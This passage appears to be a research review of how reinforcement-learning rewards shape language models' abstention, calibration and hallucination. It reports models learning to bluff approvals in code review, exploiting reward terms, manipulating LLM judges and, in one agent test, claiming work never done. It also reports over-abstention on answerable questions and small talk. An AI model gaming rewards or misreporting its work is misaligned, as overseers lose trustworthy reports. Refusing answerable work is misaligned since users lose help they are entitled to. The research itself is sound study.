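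| LongFact (open questions) | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| FactScore (open questions) | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |

On the first two tests, the model was already mostly right, and it lost three true claims for every false one it removed. On FactScore, where most of its claims had been false, it removed about ten false claims per answer and made slightly more true ones than before. The other model, MiMo-7B, lost true claims on all three tests. A model thus seems to lose the most from caution where it was already reliable, because most of what it leaves out is true.

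Accuracy on whole answers can hide this loss. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it contained no false claims, so an answer with no claims also counted. When they rewarded the model for making as many claims as it had before training, its answers became longer again, but it had the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared. Users who want thorough answers may need different settings from those who want safe ones.

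The same training worked better on short questions. Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, while its overall error rate fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. Most of the drop in MiMo's errors came early in training, and its accuracy began to rise only after the error rate had levelled off, so models seem to learn to decline questions faster than they learn to answer them correctly.

### What models can tell about their own knowledge

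Models have some internal record of what they know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found patterns of activity inside language models that differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, such as those of athletes and films. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" pattern made a chat model refuse questions about people it knew, and strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about people it didn't. The paper found these patterns in the base model, before chat training, which suggests that pretraining produces them and post-training connects them to refusal.

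But a model can recognize a name without having the answer. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about a less famous researcher, it abstained. Name familiarity was a useful guide for the less famous researcher but a misleading one for Karpathy, because the model had learned many facts about him without learning the one it needed.

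Tests of current models suggest that how often they abstain depends more on their general caution than on the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with the option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36% and 49%. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so every choice except abstaining was wrong. Abstention rose by only about 5 percentage points on average. Some of the abstentions on the original questions were probably justified, since a model may not know the answer even when it is one of the choices. But a model that knew the answer should have noticed that it was missing, and the small rise suggests that models seldom did.

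Training a model to abstain can also make it refuse many questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two sizes of a model called Trust-Align on questions with retrieved documents. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger. The original models had answered 43.2% and 52.4% of the declined questions correctly, only slightly below their overall accuracy on answerable questions, so declining the same number at random would have lost only slightly more right answers.

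*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports the opposite for its own model, which got better at both abstaining on unanswerable questions and answering the others during the same training run. *DeclineCraft* also tested this model and found that the model declined more unanswerable questions but attempted fewer answerable ones. Part of the disagreement may come from the setting, since *DeclineCraft* used the models on tasks their developers hadn't trained them for.

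Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, provide clearer evidence that better selection can reduce the capability lost by abstaining. They kept the answers of one model, Qwen3-14B, fixed and changed only the method for deciding which answers to show. The simpler method used the model's own estimate of whether an answer was correct, adjusted to match how often it had been right before. The other was a selector they trained on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. On TriviaQA, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of shown answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that is about 11 more right answers, with almost no change in the number of wrong ones.

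The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a second set of questions that it hadn't seen in training. It still beat the simpler method there, but with the penalties the researchers chose, a system that declined every question would have scored higher than either.

### Which losses better self-knowledge could prevent

The model had already produced the 11 right answers that Terven and colleagues recovered, but the simpler method withheld them because it couldn't distinguish them from errors. Many of Trust-Align's refusals have the same cause. Developers can reduce these losses with better measures of confidence, without teaching the model any new facts.

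Better choices about which answers to withhold can't prevent all of the capability loss from abstaining. Even a well-calibrated model can't tell which of its equally confident answers are wrong, and withholding them all loses the right ones too. This loss is negligible for strangers' birthdays and largest for things a model half remembers, and only more knowledge or better reasoning can reduce it. Nobody has measured how much of the total loss better choices could prevent, because nobody knows how good those choices could become.

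OpenAI is right that a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining, but the number of right answers it loses depends on how much hallucination it has to avoid. In the experiments by Kalai and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, most of the models eliminated at least 60% of their errors while losing about 6 to 13 right answers per 100 questions. To eliminate every error, a model would have to withhold every answer with any real doubt, including those that are 95% likely to be right. It would also have to be uncertain about every answer it gets wrong, which better methods of choosing which questions to answer have not yet achieved.

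## Does training on checkable tasks leave overconfidence everywhere else?

The selector that Terven and colleagues built learned from thousands of answers already marked right or wrong. In mathematics and code, a program can do the marking. For legal advice, history essays or research plans there is often no such program, and some researchers expect models to stay overconfident on these tasks however good they become at checkable ones. Their argument depends on the coverage of training, and it has five premises:

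1. Verifiable-reward training pays for answers that pass a check and usually pays nothing for abstaining.
2. This makes models attempt more questions, including questions unlike those they trained on.
3. Many subjects have no checker.
4. Developers therefore can't directly reward restraint in those subjects.
5. Benchmarks mostly sample subjects that have checkers, so rising scores don't reveal the problem.

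Most supporters defend only parts of this argument. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They add that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. That supports the premise about benchmarks, but their claim is about performance, not confidence. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, come closer to the full argument by suggesting that training on a clear-cut reward for correctness distorts how models handle uncertain or unanswerable questions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that calibration doesn't emerge from such a reward, so developers have to train for it separately.

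### What the reward pays for

Suppose a model responds to one question eight times, giving two right answers and five wrong ones and abstaining once. The usual reward is one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so the average score is 0.25. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method Wei and colleagues used, makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The right answers therefore become more likely, while the abstention becomes less likely because it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

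If all eight responses had earned no reward, none would have beaten the average and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The reward therefore discourages abstention only on questions that the model sometimes gets right, where trying to answer is often reasonable. For the coverage argument to work, the habit of trying must also spread to questions that the model has little chance of getting right.

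Much of the published research uses a reward that gives nothing for abstaining, but developers can change this whenever they have a checker. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two alternatives that score an abstention above a wrong answer: the three-valued reward of Wei and colleagues, and the range of penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy*. It notes that each fixed penalty gives a model only one balance between accuracy and the share of questions it answers. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their full training rewards, so outsiders can't tell how common such penalties have become.

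### Training on mathematics and losing "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training models to attempt checkable problems also makes them attempt other questions. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, and then tested them on questions that have no answer.

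Some of these were mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed. In one, someone writes a run of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 and 7/17, but the problem doesn't give the first number. The erased number is 7 if the run goes from 1 to 69, but 37 if it goes from 27 to 44. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Other test questions, such as where all aliens are located, came from a set called SelfAware and had nothing to do with mathematics.

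Abstention fell for every model on every set, in some cases by more than 80%. The fall on SelfAware matters most for the coverage argument because the training problems were all mathematical. But the models had seldom abstained even before training. On one set of unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the problems before training and 8% afterward. The researchers also counted a response as an abstention only if it used the exact words "I don't know" in the required format, so explaining why a problem had no solution did not count.

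To fix this, Shi and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, rewrite solvable problems so that they had no answer, and made these 10% of the training problems. The model being trained now got one point for saying "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem, but still got none for saying it on a solvable one. The table compares the models after ordinary training and after training with the 10% mix.

| Model | Unanswerable maths declined: ordinary | With mix | SelfAware questions declined: ordinary | With mix | Average accuracy on solvable maths: ordinary | With mix |
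|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 49% | 47% |

Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable questions and lost only two to four points of accuracy. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did the same only once 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Larger shares could reduce accuracy more. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

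So training on mathematics doesn't have to destroy abstention, at least on mathematics. The results for factual questions are harder to interpret, because all five tests of answerable questions were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware, and Shi and colleagues didn't check whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 99%, would still answer easy factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. The reward also taught models to recognize problems that lack an answer, but gave them no reason to decline solvable problems that were too hard for them, which is the situation behind many hallucinations.

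### Where the loss of abstention begins

Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention on a much wider range of questions. Their benchmark combines 20 data sets and includes more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some leave out a needed fact, as when an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't mention its weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers used a small language model to classify each response as an abstention or not, and it was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labeled.

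Two reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the ordinary assistants they were made from, and the drop extended to mathematics and science. When one of them had more time to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out.

This is weaker evidence against verifiable rewards than it seems, because both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from stronger reasoning models, not directly from such rewards. *Tulu 3* provides a more direct test, since its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the model abstained less after the verifiable-reward stage than before it. But on questions with missing facts, abstention had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model was learning to imitate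 written answers.

The benchmark's main score is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, so a model that declined everything would get full marks. Kirichenko and colleagues chose this score because models seldom declined questions that did have answers. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable. The benchmark has no category for answerable questions that the model can't answer.

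Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fill part of that gap in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They counted how many ordinary factual questions models left unattempted at different stages of training, and they call the increase in attempts "attempt inflation". In the table, accuracy and calibration error cover only the questions that all the compared models attempted.

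| Model | Kind of training | Questions unattempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | Following instructions | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| | Imitating a reasoning model | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Following instructions | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| | Imitating a reasoning model | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
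| | Reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek | Following instructions (V3) | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| | Reinforcement learning (R1) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In both sizes of Qwen, nearly all the new attempts appeared when the model learned to imitate a reasoning model. The versions trained with reinforcement learning attempted about as many questions as the versions trained by imitation, and were slightly better calibrated. Verifiable rewards may still be the original cause, because the model they imitated, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with such rewards. But R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on the questions both attempted. Tu and colleagues describe R1's accuracy on the newly attempted questions as modest, and say these side effects are neither inevitable nor unique to verifiable rewards.

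Training with verifiable rewards can also make a model overconfident on the kind of problem it trained on, if the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model became more confident even in its wrong answers, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

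### What newer models do

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025 and developers have since replaced them, but the pattern persists in newer open models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning and instruction-following versions of six models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. They warned the models that a question might lack information. The instruction-following versions were on average better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others, while the reasoning versions were worse at it.

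People did better than all the reasoning models, but the comparison is uneven. The 83 participants could abstain by choosing "not definitively answerable" instead of "answerable", whereas the researchers judged the models' abstention from free responses.

Reasoning models often fail to abstain even after detecting that a question lacks necessary information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't reflect this. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), Gu, Li and colleagues tested a mix of open and closed models that did well on complete questions. The models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, although they typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of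 their reasoning.

Gu and colleagues then trained two open models on problems with missing facts. Abstention by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking rose from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the model noticed that something was missing in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered some questions after noticing they were incomplete. They closed most of the gap between noticing and abstaining by making the model state whether a question was answerable before it tried to solve it. Their reward also deducted a point for declining a complete question, which discouraged the model from declining everything. Tsvilodub and colleagues improved abstention by an average of 14.7% with a reward that penalized reasoning after the model had worked out whether anything was missing. Their models kept their ability to answer complete questions.

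Commercial models differ from one another more than you would expect from the coverage argument. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA, although both reason before answering, and abstention rates also varied widely in the test on Arctic science. Developers don't disclose how much verifiable-reward training each model received, but the cautious ones probably had some. Rewarding only right answers tends to make models attempt more questions, including those outside the training subjects, but developers can evidently counteract this.

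### Subjects without a checker

Developers have a harder task where no program can judge the answer. Tu and colleagues list examples such as the quality of a long explanation, success over a whole conversation and whether a refusal was appropriate. Developers often use another language model as the judge, but small changes in the setup can shift its scores by as much as the improvements researchers report. Models can also learn to manipulate the judge.

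Even so, developers can reward restraint in these subjects, because a judge or a human rater can give credit for admitting doubt. The reward will be less reliable, since it depends on what the judge finds convincing. But developers wouldn't need a reward in every subject if restraint learned on checkable questions carried over to the rest. The coverage argument would then fail, even if models attempt too much today.

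Some subjects that seem checkable can be checked in only one direction. A failing test proves that a program is wrong, but no number of passed tests proves that it is right. Someone training a model to review code can verify "this is buggy" when the model supplies a failing input, but they can't verify "this is correct" in the same way, so they have to decide how much to reward a claim that may be a guess.

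### When bluffing pays

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out what a model learns from such a reward. The model reads a function and answers either CORRECT, or BUGGY with an input that is supposed to make the function fail. CORRECT always earns *b* points. BUGGY earns *r* points if the input exposes a bug, and nothing otherwise. On a buggy program, the model can bluff by answering CORRECT and collect *b* for certain. Or it can look for the bug, which succeeds with probability *p* and so earns *pr* on average. Honesty pays better when

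pr > b, or equivalently pr/b > 1.

One of their examples is a function for the *n*th term of a sequence that starts at *a* and rises by *d* each time. It should return a + (n − 1)d, but the buggy version returns a + (n − 2)d. The inputs a = 1, d = 2 and n = 5 prove that it is buggy, because the fifth term of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 is 9 and the function returns 7.

Suppose a model finds a failing input in 75% of its attempts, and bluffing by answering CORRECT scores 1 point. If a proven bug is worth 1.2 points, an attempt scores 0.9 on average. In a group of four attempts and four bluffs, the average score is 0.95. The bluffs score 0.05 above it and the attempts 0.05 below, so training makes bluffing more common. If a proven bug is worth 2 points instead, an attempt scores 1.5 on average, which is 0.25 above the group's average of 1.25. The two choices have the same average score when a proven bug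 is worth about 1.33 points.

The rule also covers abstention, with the roles reversed. Suppose a right answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. Adding λ to every score doesn't change which response is better, and it makes a wrong answer worth 0, abstaining worth λ and a right answer worth 1 + λ. Answering then has the higher expected score when p(1 + λ) > λ, where p is the probability of being right. This is the confidence threshold described earlier. For a model that is right 70% of the time, answering and abstaining have equal expected scores when the penalty is about 2.3 points. Above that, the model may learn to claim ignorance of everything.

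### The race

The success rate *p* changes during training. A checker rewards only real bugs, so a model that keeps looking gets better at finding them. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a race between this improvement and bluffing. If *p* starts slightly below the threshold, it may rise above it before bluffs replace the model's attempts to find bugs.

They tested the idea mainly on a logic task, where a model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. The model bluffed if it said the statement follows without giving a valid proof. As a control, they used a "lottery" that rewarded the honest verdict at random, as often as the untrained model would have earned the reward from the checker. The lottery gave the model no reason to improve. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, five of the runs with a checker stayed honest, while all nine with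 the lottery collapsed into bluffing.

They tested seven combinations of task and starting model in all. A run counted as surviving if, at its end, the model gave the honest verdict in at least 60% of the relevant cases, and as collapsed if it did so in at most 20%. For grade-school mathematics, the honest response was to answer rather than claim ignorance. Of the ratios at which every run with a checker had the same outcome, the table gives those closest to the threshold.

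| Task and starting model | Starting success rate | Every run collapsed at pr/b of | Every run survived at pr/b of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 77% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 86% | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 66% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 77% | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 73.5% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
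| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 70.8% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 70.1% | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, although the rule used only the success rate before training. In grade-school mathematics, the model kept answering at the equivalent of a penalty of about 3 points, but learned to abstain on nearly everything at about 9.

The race also suggests a way to train with a smaller reward. The extra training in the table rewarded only verdicts with valid proofs, which raised the model's success rate. On three-level proofs, models that had this extra training first ended up 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for models trained under the same reward without it.

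### The early dip and the upper limit

A code reviewer also sees programs that really are correct. Training it to say CORRECT about those makes it more likely to say the same about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore give a fuller condition for a training step to make the model more honest:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the pull from the correct programs. κ is large at first and shrinks as the model settles on its answers to those programs. A run slightly above the threshold therefore first moves towards bluffing, then recovers.

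On two-level logic, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% in runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. On code, honesty fell nearly to zero at a ratio of 1.25 and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped training during the dip would wrongly conclude that the reward had failed. Training one code model only on buggy programs removed the dip, but after 30 steps the model was calling every correct program buggy.

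Too large a reward for proven bugs can also push a model to call correct programs wrong, which limits how large that reward can usefully be. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that on code the limit would be a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct. The excessive reward had replaced false approvals with false reports of bugs, which are also hallucinations.

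### How far the small models reach

The word "bluffing" implies that the model has the information it fails to report, and there is some evidence that it does. Before training on two-level logic, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. After a collapse, the classifier still scored the statement that followed from the rules higher than the one that didn't in 92–99% of pairs. But the scores had shifted towards "follows", so the training had changed the model's internal activity as well as its output.

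The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps. Many of the outcomes in the table come from a single run. The rule also assumes a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's average from each score. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that for one of their logic models this would move the threshold to r = b, whatever the success rate.

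They also deliberately gave the models an incentive to bluff. They had hidden tests that would have exposed every buggy program, but they rewarded the answer CORRECT without running those tests. On logic problems, rewarding only verdicts with valid proofs kept the models at least 90% honest throughout. In real training on code, a bluff would be rewarded only where the tests missed a bug.

The basic incentive should still apply to large models, because it follows from the reward and the training method, not from model size. The depth of the dip and the upper limit depend on measurements from particular small models, so those numbers probably won't carry over. Bottman and Oblomkov say they haven't tested the threshold at larger scale or on open-ended tasks.

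Their arithmetic suggests what could happen in a subject with no checker. If nothing can confirm a careful answer, no reward *r* depends on whether it is right. If a judge also rewards confident answers that merely sound right, bluffing scores higher than answering carefully, however skilled the model is. A judge that gave enough credit for well-founded doubt could reverse this.

### What benchmarks leave out

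Two recent tests of AI research agents show how much an automatic score can miss. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 research problems and scored the results numerically. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers, and scientists at US national laboratories set the conditions that each follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that its own records contradicted.

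This contrast fits the coverage argument. An agent can assert anything in a paper, but asserting that its method works doesn't improve a measured result. Xuan's scores alone wouldn't show that agents make so many false claims. Still, the tasks differ in many ways, and neither test included agents without verifiable-reward training, so the comparison can't show that such training caused the false claims. The agents also had records of what they had done, so some of the claims may be closer to lies than to overconfident guesses.

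Open-ended research is also hard for reasons other than the lack of a checker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents hadn't seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, even though the gains were measurable. The test covered only one technique, but it suggests that agents struggle with novelty even when success is easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers agents wrote in a separate open-ended test, which could reflect either the lack of a checker or difficulty with novelty.

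Many headline benchmark scores, including most of the Artificial Analysis index, do come from tasks with a definite answer or a program to check the work. But some benchmarks, such as *AbstentionBench* and *Into the Unknown*, were designed to find the failures those scores miss, and they found them. Buyers can consult such tests to learn how a model behaves on tasks without a checker, but the tests are expensive to run where experts have to set the standard for each task.

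## Can restraint learned on checkable questions carry over to others?

Experts can't mark every answer during training either, so the coverage argument depends largely on whether a model that learns to abstain from mathematics questions it would get wrong also does so in law or history.

Three things could carry over. A model might abstain more on every kind of question, including those it could answer. It might get better at estimating its own uncertainty, so that it assigns lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones even in a subject it never trained on. Or it might learn which kinds of questions it often gets wrong, such as those about obscure dates, which would help little with a subject missing from its training.

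Any of these could raise abstention. They could also lower calibration error, because a model can be calibrated even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. A better test of whether a model can detect its own uncertainty is to pick one right and one wrong answer at random and check whether the model gave the right one higher confidence. A model that can't detect its uncertainty would pass half the time on average, counting each tie as half a pass.

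### Caution spreads easily

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity linked to abstaining, which the researchers found using only question-answering tests. When they strengthened this pattern on other prompts, abstention rose from at most 44% to between 88% and 98% on subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about fast-changing facts. But it also rose on small talk, from 8–14% to 64–90%. A Llama model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context.

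That experiment changed the models' activity directly, but training can also change when a model abstains. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten training steps on a single unanswerable problem were enough to do this in a reasoning model. Models that Shi and colleagues trained partly on unanswerable mathematics also declined factual questions, and general caution may explain this too.

Learned abstention can also be too rare or too frequent on new questions. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained small classifiers to read a language model's internal activity and choose "cannot answer" when a question lacked necessary information. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one classifier abstained on only 8% of such questions in a set it hadn't trained on. Another abstained on 91% and 70% of the answerable questions in two new sets. On a model with 7 billion parameters, abstention carried over,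 but one classifier scored 0.682 on a new set, compared with 0.702 for simply offering the model "cannot answer" as an option.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the training reward depend on the model's confidence. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers how sure it should be and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A checker sets c to 1 if the answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is

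c − (q − c)².

The first term is the usual reward for a right answer. The second subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.8² = −0.64.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The subtracted part is zero only when q equals p, so honest confidence earns the most:

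| Stated confidence | Average reward if 70% likely to be right | Average reward if 30% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 70% | **0.49** | −0.07 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.33 | **0.09** |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The model also has an incentive to give its best answer, because its maximum average score is p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

This works only if the squared gap isn't weighted too heavily. If its weight were doubled, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that small models exploit this. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions with some of the source documents removed, its accuracy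 on the hardest questions was 9.6% with the doubled term and 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy with the doubled term fell to almost zero. With Damani and colleagues' original formula, accuracy stayed close to the correctness-only level on most sets, and the model was well calibrated on another set of mathematics problems. These results replicate the method's main effect, though mostly on the kinds of questions the models had trained on.

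### Results on untrained subjects

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to doubt its answer. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary reward for correctness. The last two columns show how often the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one.

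| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: RLCR | Calibration error: ordinary | Calibration error: RLCR | Right answer rated higher: ordinary | Right answer rated higher: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 50% | 69% |
| HotpotQA → six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 50% | 68% |
| Mathematics → mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 47% | 67% |
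| Mathematics → five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 52% | 60% |

The model trained on HotpotQA distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well on the other sets, which included mathematics and graduate-level science, as on HotpotQA itself. General caution can't explain that, so the model seems to have carried over some sense of its own uncertainty. Training on mathematics carried over less. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the other sets only from 0.46 to 0.39.

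Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error often remains high on subjects the model wasn't trained on, and that the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers. The test sets for those subjects all have short answers that a program can mark, which the researchers needed to measure calibration this way. The results therefore show transfer between subjects, but not from short answers to legal advice or research plans.

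Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used the same reward formula to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA's short factual questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459. They say this proves that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. But the model got only about 6% of the questions right, so it could have had almost no calibration error by claiming 6% confidence every time. Better evidence is that it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 70% of the time, up from 56%. GPT-5 did so 84% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.098, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-5 to judge its confidence.

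### The cost outside the training subjects

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured what share of questions a model could answer while getting no more than 5% of its answers wrong. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, a model could answer 34.7% of HotpotQA questions and 12.3% of questions from other datasets. One reason it could not answer more was that it stated its confidence only in round figures such as 0.8 or 0.9, so its best answers had the same confidence as slightly weaker ones.

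Their own method, CARE, compares answers to different questions. It pools several hundred answers, sorts them by confidence and finds the cut-off that lets through the most answers within a given error limit. Right answers earn a reward for being above the cut-off and wrong ones for being below it. CARE raised the two figures to 74.7% and 23.6%. Results on a smaller Gemma model were mixed. After training on HotpotQA, it could answer 5.0% of questions from other sets with CARE, compared with 7.8% with RLCR.

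When it answered every question, the larger CARE model was right on 87.6% of HotpotQA questions and 58.0% of the others. To meet the 5% limit, it could therefore keep at least 71 of about 88 right answers per 100 questions on HotpotQA, but at most 24 of 58 on the others. Restraint carried over to the other questions, but the model had to withhold a much larger share of its right answers there.

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) also found that trained restraint carried over between sets of factual questions. The researchers trained models on TriviaQA to test each answer with a related question, answer the original question again and abstain if the two answers to the original disagreed. For Gemma-2-9B, the share of answers that were right rose from 78% to 88% on TriviaQA and from 44% to 56% on HotpotQA, which it hadn't been trained on. It still gave about 94% of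 the answers it had originally got right on TriviaQA and 81% on HotpotQA.

### Stating the target in the prompt

When a model reports its confidence, someone still has to decide which answers to withhold. With an explicit confidence target, the user states a threshold in the prompt, as in an open rubric, and the model decides whether to answer. The model has to follow whatever threshold it is given, unlike a model trained with a fixed penalty. Wu and colleagues trained a model with a random threshold for each question, but the threshold had little effect on how often the model abstained.

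*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces the failure to the way standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Suppose a model gives two right answers and six wrong ones. A wrong answer loses 1 point if the confidence target is 50% and 9 points if it is 90%. But after the division, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The size matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

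*EchoSpec* (2026), which trained agents to search for evidence, found the same problem. With a penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer, an agent should answer whenever it is more than about 9% likely to be right. But under standard GRPO, the agents were declining 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps.

The confidence-target study removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. It trained models on mathematics and HotpotQA, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model now responded to the target, though its accuracy still fell short of 90% at the highest setting.

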